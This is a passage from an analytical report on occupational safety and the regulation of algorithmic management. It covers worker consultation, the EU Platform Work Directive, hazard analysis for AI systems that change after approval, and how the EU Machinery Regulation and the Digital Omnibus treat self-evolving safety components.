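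The evidence for these cases comes almost entirely from documents, and most of the cases come from places where cooperation was already good. They show how participation can change a system, but not how many injuries it prevents. Speakers at the EU-OSHA summit offered somewhat broader evidence. Armanda Cetrulo compared two car-industry firms that used software to manage work. The Italian firm involved workers in an extensive risk assessment, and its operators reported less stress and more control. The Belgian firm put productivity first and had intense work and high staff turnover. But the Italian firm was a small supplier and the Belgian one a large manufacturer, so participation may explain only part of the difference. Elsbeth de Korte reported, from a project using survey data, that strong participation, transparency and practices that increase autonomy can halve the harmful effects of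 algorithmic management on stress and workload. That estimate is for all three measures combined, and firms that consult their workers may also treat them better in other ways.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's strongest rules on these matters are in the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which applies to digital labour platforms, such as apps that assign deliveries. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive would not normally cover the invented warehouse, whose pickers are ordinary employees on one site, but it is still a useful model there.

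The directive requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of automated decisions and discuss them with a human contact. If they request a review of a serious decision, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. These rights extend to the self-employed. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The people who oversee the systems must have the authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Article 26 of the AI Act lacks this protection against dismissal and discipline, which the warehouse supervisor needs most.

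Platforms must assess the risks their systems create, including accidents, psychosocial risks and ergonomic risks such as strain, and introduce preventive measures. They may not use the systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or otherwise endangers their health. These duties protect only workers with an employment relationship, so a courier whom the platform has wrongly classed as self-employed must first have that classification overturned. "Undue pressure" has no numerical threshold, and neither does "excessive or unreasonable" in New South Wales.

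The directive also goes further than the AI Act on emotions. It forbids platforms to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, whatever the source. A platform that used software to detect anger in a courier's text messages would break this rule, but an employer that used the same software on a picker's messages would fall outside the AI Act's ban. This difference in protection is hard to justify.

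Formal rights may achieve little where workers are scattered and few belong to a union. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, told the EU-OSHA summit that without enforcement "we are talking only about paperwork".

### Employers' concerns

According to Molina and colleagues, employers who resist negotiating over these systems worry about competitiveness and losing control of management decisions. They also raise practical objections about cost, secrecy and delay.

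Consulting workers costs little. A two-hour workshop with six pickers takes 12 hours of paid time, compared with the 480 hours that 60 pickers work in one shift. Outside experts cost much more, and a small employer might reasonably object to paying for one to examine a product that thousands of other firms also use. The Platform Work Directive limits this burden by making platforms pay for the representatives' expert only if they have more than 250 workers in the country. Requiring suppliers to disclose hazards would help small employers more, since each supplier would do the work once for all its customers.

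Employers have a fair reason to keep source code secret, since competitors could copy a model's design, but this is a weak reason to withhold target times. A picker who wants to know whether the pace is safe needs to see the minimum times, the data behind them and how the employer uses her scans. The Spanish rules show that a government can make employers disclose most of this without disclosing the code. Workers' representatives who need to see more could agree to keep it confidential.

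Delay is the most serious objection where a model changes every week, because talks about each version could not keep up. Krzywdzinski and colleagues found that some German works councils also have few experts of their own and tend to take a defensive approach to new technology. The German contact centre in EU-OSHA's case studies avoided bargaining over each version by agreeing on how the tools may be used. Its pilot agreement prohibits using workforce analytics to monitor individuals' performance or behaviour, and a joint group of experts evaluates how the company uses the tools. Pickers and their employer could likewise negotiate the minimum target times and the permitted uses of scan data, and reopen talks only when someone wants to change either.

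## Systems that learn or change after the safety analysis

A hazard analysis describes a system as it was when the analysts studied it, but the system may change afterwards. In the invented warehouse, the developer retrains the task model every week, the vehicles' supplier sends out new software, and the shelves hold different goods in December than in May. These changes can also make the minimum target times agreed between pickers and their employer out of date, because those times come from trials with particular goods, people and software.

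### Five kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example in the warehouse | What it can invalidate in the hazard analysis | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning during use | A vehicle learns from its own journeys that people in one aisle usually step back, and starts braking later there | The account of how the controller decides, and every loss scenario built on it | Possibly nobody, because there is no new version to announce |
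| Scheduled retraining | Monday's task model sets shorter times for heavy picks | Test results, and the list of contexts in which an assignment is unsafe | The developer knows that it happened, and the pickers feel the effect |
| A supplier's update | New software lets the vehicles reverse out of an aisle | The control structure, which now lacks a control action | The supplier, and the employer if the supplier explains the change |
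| Drift in the surroundings | The employer starts selling pet food in 15-kilogram bags | The model's process model, and the minimum times | The staff who ordered the bags, and the pickers |
| People adapting to the system | Pickers learn that vehicles always stop for them, and walk out in front | Assumptions about how people respond to machines and instructions | Colleagues, who may see no reason to report it |

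Only a small subset of AI applications learn during use, according to Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, although this kind attracts the most attention. Most models stay fixed between releases, so an employer is more likely to meet the other four kinds.

Drift is a change in a system's data, surroundings or use that makes its earlier test results a poor guide to how it performs now. The heavy bags are an example. The software has not changed since last month and would pass the same tests again, so a developer who looked only at the program would find nothing to investigate.

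One kind of change can also cause another. Suppose pickers discover that scanning an item before lifting it makes them look four seconds faster. The developer retrains the model on these scans, and the next version shortens the target time by four seconds. Pickers who used to scan honestly now have to scan early to meet it. Supervisors also adapt, and may lose the skill they need to notice these changes.

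### Why approval before use is not enough

The argument has three premises:

1. A hazard analysis holds only while its assumptions do.
2. A system that learns can break those assumptions without a visible fault.
3. Approval before use checks the assumptions once, at the start.

If all three are true, approval before use cannot show that the system is still safe a year later.

The first premise applies to every engineered system. At Moerdijk, people relied on an old test of a catalyst whose composition had since changed. Machine learning makes this problem more frequent. The warehouse's developer, for example, changes the model 52 times a year.

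The second premise is plausible because a retrained model may have no defect that an inspector could identify. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, argue that traditional hazard analysis works best on systems that are mostly deterministic and do not learn or adapt. They prefer STPA for AI, but leave to future work the systems that modify their own training, for which this premise matters most.

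Even a model that has stopped learning can behave unexpectedly. Beckers (2025) explains in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article in a German accident insurers' journal, that very small changes in conditions can sometimes have a large effect on an AI system's decision. Nobody can test every condition, so Beckers concludes that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that such a system is safe.

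The third premise is open to challenge, because a regulator could approve a range of future changes along with the first version. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the AI Act's approval procedures assume a system is checked at a single point, but that the Act exempts changes the developer planned and documented at the outset. It remains unclear whether a change counts as "foreseen" when a system drifts unpredictably but stays within known bounds.

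*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves after delivery, treats each update as the thing to approve. But existing robot standards assume fixed behaviour, and there is no agreed way to audit a change afterwards. The survey finds changes easier to audit when they occur outside the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), for example in separate code. It also asks whether the manufacturer, the operator or "the evolution mechanism itself" should answer for an injury. A mechanism cannot owe anyone a duty, so the choice is between the manufacturer and the operator.

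The argument therefore holds against approving one version of a system and then leaving it alone, but it does not rule out approving a process for changing the system, provided that someone competent tests the results.

### Constraining behaviour without predicting it

A defender of STPA could reply that the method produces constraints, which can hold however the model changes, so it never relied on predicting the model's behavior. For example, if a separate program replaces every target time below the minimum, the model cannot send a 20-second target to a handset, whatever it has learned.

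This reply works where somebody can check the constraint. Even a clearly worded constraint, such as "A vehicle must stop when a person is in its path", can be hard to check. If the vehicle detects people only through a camera system that relies on machine learning, a checking program that uses the same system will also miss anyone the system misses. The log will record an empty lane, and the vehicle will appear to have been right to keep moving. A laser scanner would provide an independent check, at least for anything that crosses its beam.

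Some constraints have no such check. A hospital might require its AI program to warn of every patient developing sepsis. Nobody can tell at the time that a warning is missing, because that would require the diagnosis the program is supposed to help with. The hospital can count missed cases over several months and demand a better model, but it cannot intervene at the moment the program misses a patient.

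Even a constraint that a program can check depends on a prediction about the world. The minimum times assume that the trials still represent the work, so after the 15-kilogram bags arrive, every assignment may pass the check even though the pace is harmful. STPA reduces the problem because watching a few numbers that people chose is easier than predicting what a trained model will do, but someone still has to watch them.

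### What a clean record can show

An employer may prefer to judge the system by its results. The longer the record without injuries, the stronger the evidence that the changes have done no harm.

Suppose every shift has the same chance, p, of an injury, independently of the others. The probability of n shifts in a row without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% probability:

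(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean shifts, the bound is about 3/300, or 1%. The true chance may be much lower, but the record alone doesn't show that.

| Clean shifts | Time in the warehouse | Upper bound, exact | Upper bound, 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 week | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 63 | 3 weeks | 4.6% | 4.8% |
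| 300 | About 14 weeks | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,092 | 52 weeks | 0.27% | 0.27% |

Each version of the task model runs for one week (21 shifts) before the developer replaces it. A week without injuries therefore supports only the claim that the chance of an injury is below about 13 to 14% per shift, and the count restarts with the next version.

That bound is too loose to be useful. With the 3.6 injuries a year assumed earlier, the ordinary chance of an injury is about 0.33% per shift. A version ten times as dangerous would still have about an even chance of finishing its week without an injury, so the site manager might consider it a success.

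The calculation also favors the employer, because it assumes that pickers report every injury and that a dangerous version injures them while it is running. A picker whose back wears out over three years will have worked under more than 150 versions, and weekly records cannot show which of them caused the damage.

### When evidence carries over between versions

The employer could accumulate 300 clean shifts in about 14 weeks if it could combine the records of different versions. Whether it can combine them depends on what changed and which injury is being assessed. Retraining the task model does not alter the vehicles' brakes or the fence, so most of the evidence about people getting past the fence still applies. The employer can reuse evidence about strained backs only if it can show that the new version sets a similar pace.

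The developer could show this by running both versions on the same recorded work, such as 10,000 past picks, comparing the old and new target times, and having somebody examine the largest differences. The developer can do this before any picker uses the new version. But the test cannot show how pickers will respond to the new times, because they were working under the old ones when the picks were recorded.

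The comparison should also include a fixed baseline. If weekly retraining cut a 50-second target by 1% each time, each cut would be half a second or less and no weekly comparison would look alarming, but after 22 weeks the target would be about 40 seconds.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found a similar gap when they applied STPA and two related methods to AI agents that write code inside a generic AI company. In the rules they reconstructed from public documents, reviewers check individual changes, but no one is assigned to check the cumulative effect of those changes on the safeguards. Companies may do this privately, so the gap may exist only in what they publish.

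An analyst could give less weight to shifts worked with older versions. If last week's shifts count half as much as this week's, those from the week before a quarter as much, and so on, the total can never exceed 42 shifts, so the bound never falls below about 7%. To reach 300 shifts, each week would have to count 93% as much as the week after it. The analyst would have to justify that weight from what the retraining changed, because statistics cannot determine it.

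Counting something more common than injuries is often better. The model makes 907,200 assignments a week. If none falls below the minimum time, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 3.3 in a million on the chance of a violation per assignment. However, assignments are not independent, since one mistaken carton weight could affect thousands of them.

### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy deals with all five kinds of change.

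| Remedy | Learning and retraining | Supplier's update | Drift in the surroundings | People adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the model | Prevents both | Helps only if the employer can refuse updates | No help, and may make it worse | No help |
| Fixed limits outside the model | Limit the harm | Limit the harm if the update leaves them alone | Help while the limits are still right | Help if people cannot bypass them |
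| Monitoring with a fallback | Can detect both | Can detect its effects | Can detect it if someone measures the right thing | Often misses it |
| Indicators based on assumptions | Can detect both | Can detect its effects | Can detect it if the assumption is on the list | Can detect it if the assumption is on the list |
| Management of change | Covers retraining | Covers it if the employer knows | Covers it only if someone decided on the change | Rarely covers it |
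| Change plan approved in advance | Covers planned changes | Covers planned changes | No direct help | No direct help |
| Review before an update | Covers retraining | Covers it if the employer knows | Other triggers may apply | Other triggers may apply |

**Freezing the model** means fixing its parameters so that it cannot learn further. This lets evidence about each version build up. If the developer retrained the warehouse's model every 13 weeks, each version would run for 273 shifts, enough to support a bound of about 1.1%. But a frozen model gets out of date. A version trained in September may misjudge the Christmas rush, and its stability does not make it safe if it sets targets for the wrong goods.

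**Fixed limits outside the model** let it learn without being able to change those limits. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of general-purpose models for robots, makes this one of its criteria for industrial use: learning must not be able to bypass the separate safety logic, and the system's safety must be verified again after any retraining.

For now, Beckers recommends a stricter arrangement. An AI system may assist the operator but not replace any conventional safety functions, which must already reduce the risk as far as required. This is sound when the system is installed, but a forklift driver who learns to trust an assistant's warnings may look behind less often over time. The driver then depends on the AI for safety, even though it is not formally counted as a safety measure.

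**Monitoring with a fallback** means measuring the system's inputs and outputs and switching to a simpler mode when they leave the tested range. The warehouse could compare each day's carton weights and target times with the baseline, and stop using target times if the difference is too large. If the check is done only at the end of each day, about 130,000 assignments go out before it runs. Carlucci and colleagues found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid control action ineffective. Supervisors also need to practice the fallback, because those who have never run the floor without target times will be reluctant to start on the busiest day of the year.

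**Leveson's indicators** are based on the assumptions behind the safety analysis. Companies often track general figures such as injury rates, which change only after people get hurt. Leveson proposes that analysts write down what must remain true for their analysis to hold, decide how to check it, and plan what to do if it becomes false. One assumption in the warehouse is that pickers have time to fetch the step stool. The safety officer could watch 20 high picks a month and lengthen the target times if pickers didn't fetch the stool for more than two of them.

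These indicators are the only remedy in the table that directly addresses habits and surroundings as well as software. Their weakness is that people can list only the assumptions they know they are making, so a belief that nobody questions, like the one about the catalyst at Moerdijk, is easy to leave out.

**Management of change** comes from the process industries. In 1974, staff at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe gave way about two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people. US process safety rules now require companies that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to consider, before making a change, its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The companies must also train the workers it affects. Replacing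 a part with one of the same specification is exempt.

A pump should behave like another of the same specification, but retraining is meant to change how a model behaves. A retrained model is therefore not a replacement of this sort, even though it has the same architecture and does the same job. But if a full review were required every week, people would soon sign the form without reading it. A practical system would use a quick automatic comparison for ordinary retraining and a full review for anything larger. It would still miss changes that nobody decided to make, such as pickers getting used to the vehicles.

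The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the maker of an AI medical device to submit a **change plan** with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

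A plan for the task model might allow weekly retraining on new scans, forbid any change to the minimum times, and require each new version to be compared with the baseline on 10,000 past picks. If a version's average target was more than 1% shorter than the baseline's, it would go to the safety officer. The plan should also name someone who can restore the previous version. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published rules name who can expand an AI system's use, but not who can reduce it. The larger difficulty is that the FDA reviews medical plans, whereas a warehouse and its software supplier would usually approve their own.

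Under Safe Work Australia's guidance, employers must review their control measures before a change, such as a software update, that is likely to bring new or different risks that the measures may not control. This is easy to add to existing practice, but it depends on somebody judging the update beforehand, which is difficult when the employer receives only a two-line release note.

The guidance also requires a review when someone identifies a new hazard, when consultation with workers shows a need for one, or when a health and safety representative asks for one on reasonable grounds. These triggers could prompt reviews that management of change would not. For example, a representative who sees colleagues walking in front of vehicles can request a review even though no software has changed.

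For the task model, the most sensible combination is probably less frequent retraining, a hard limit on target times, and a short list of assumptions that somebody checks on the floor. The developer's ability to retrain the model weekly is not enough reason to do so. Quarterly retraining provides 13 times as much evidence about each version, which makes it the better choice if the employer loses only a little speed.

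### Self-evolving behaviour in EU machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals with some of these changes for machines such as the warehouse's vehicles. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), gives the date as 14 January, but a later correction changed it.

The regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The same applies to such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine, unless they have already been assessed and passed as separate products. Only the learned safety system needs this assessment, not the whole machine. A camera that stops a vehicle when it detects a picker performs a safety function. The task model's purpose is to assign work, so it doesn't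 count as performing a safety function, although it may lead to more injuries.

The reasons, given in Recital 54 of the regulation's explanatory preamble, are that these systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected, which can make harm more likely and more severe. But the regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a camera that keeps learning from the pickers it sees, but it is less clear whether it covers the more common case of a model that the manufacturer trained once and then froze.

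Intertek reads the term broadly, to cover any system whose behaviour came from learning, including a frozen neural network. Intertek sells assessments and would gain customers from this reading, which is a reason to examine its argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

The text gives each side some support. Under recital 55 of the European Union's original text, the requirement should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving", which seems to describe a frozen model. Manufacturers must also assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which suggests change after sale. But recital 55 also describes the exempt software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which is an odd description of a trained network. A frozen model also depends on data and is as opaque as one that is still learning.

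The wording slightly favours the narrow reading, but the reasons for the rule favour the broad one. A further, practical argument for including frozen models is that an outside assessment is most informative when the assessor tests the same version that people will work beside. The narrow reading would therefore exempt the systems for which a single assessment works best.

For the camera, the choice of reading may matter less at first, because devices that detect people are on a second list in the regulation. Manufacturers of devices on that list may assess their own products only if they fully apply official standards covering every relevant requirement. Otherwise, they must involve an outside body under either reading. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards cover the new requirements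 only partly, especially on AI. The narrow reading will save manufacturers more once suitable standards exist.

A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", but the definition excludes anything the manufacturer foresaw or planned. An unplanned change counts only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires certain further protective measures, such as new guards that require changes to the safety control system. Suppose an unplanned update makes the camera worse at recognising people in dark coats. If the remedy is to retrain the camera or restore the old version, the update arguably falls outside the definition even though it is dangerous.

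Manufacturers must at least include foreseeable software updates in their original risk assessment. This requirement resembles a change plan approved in advance, but with less detail about how to test each update.

The European Commission is preparing a guide that might settle the meaning of "self-evolving". Its drafters include representatives of industry, unions and assessment bodies, according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Machinery Experts Group Meeting 07 November 2025* (2025). The group on AI safety functions had 41 members and planned three drafting teams. By April 2026, the Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described a "wide variety of positions", and the group's leader had written a base text for members to comment on.

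IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the AI chapter still lacked full approval. Experts had endorsed chapters on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines a few days earlier. Even the finished chapter will not be legally binding, so a court could decide the question differently. To avoid this uncertainty, the manufacturer of a camera with a frozen model can pay for an outside assessment now.

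### The Digital Omnibus and machinery

Machines with AI safety components were also due to come under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties no longer apply directly. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU.

The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the wording. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI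 Act to show that they comply.

Incident reports and monitoring after sale matter most for systems that change, because they can reveal problems that did not exist when an assessor examined the product. If the delegated acts impose only weak monitoring and reporting duties, safety will depend too heavily on approval before use.

Lawmakers justified the move by saying that applying both laws to one machine might create overlaps, that machinery has its own characteristics, and that a single set of rules would be simpler. They also said that protection must remain consistent with the AI Act. Industry had pressed for the change. In PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, the German machinery association VDMA complained of "burdensome double regulation" and argued that the law already regulated machine safety strictly, including the use of AI. About 98% of companies in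 the sector are small or medium-sized, so the cost of following two procedures is a serious concern.

In Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, and that the change leaves workers and manufacturers waiting for rules whose content nobody knows. It also argues that standards cannot fill the gap, because they explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. The ETUC imagines a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

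The Omnibus partly supports the unions on duplication. Recital 37 says that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI and complements product laws "without duplicating them", while recital 42 cites possible overlaps to justify moving machinery. Both can be true, since two laws with different requirements may still require two sets of paperwork. But that is a reason to combine the paperwork, which the AI Act already allowed to some extent, and not obviously a reason to move the requirements.

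The complaint about a gap until 2028 is only partly fair. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that stayed directly under the Act. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its replacement rules by the time those duties apply. Workers have lost a year compared with the original timetable, mainly because of the postponement rather than machinery's move. The move adds uncertainty about what the rules will contain. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) likewise concludes that the effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts.

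The ETUC also overstates its case in saying that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent obligations specific to AI. Besides the outside assessment, the regulation requires certain self-evolving machines to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way and to record data on their safety decisions, which must be kept for a year. However, the stated purpose of that record is to let a national authority check compliance, so it might not help the forklift driver or a safety representative. If the narrow reading of "self-evolving" prevails, a forklift with a frozen model might not have to keep the record at all.

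Unions also worry that lawmakers could narrow the definition of a "safety component" and exempt products such as the forklift's brake from the high-risk rules. The Omnibus did narrow the definition, so a component now performs a safety function only if its developer intended it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An emergency brake clearly meets this test. The definition still includes components whose failure would endanger someone, whatever their purpose.

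The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate that second part with software that improves the efficiency of a gas appliance. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the software is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. The draft also counts "performance instability or drift" as a possible failure, which helps with systems that change. The ETUC's fear is therefore more about a further narrowing than about the present text.

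The timetable is the easiest part for the Commission to improve. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act, which they can extend by two more. An act adopted in the spring of 2028 could therefore meet the August deadline but leave manufacturers only a few weeks to redesign a product. The ETUC has asked for a clear timetable with milestones well before then, which would help manufacturers as much as workers.
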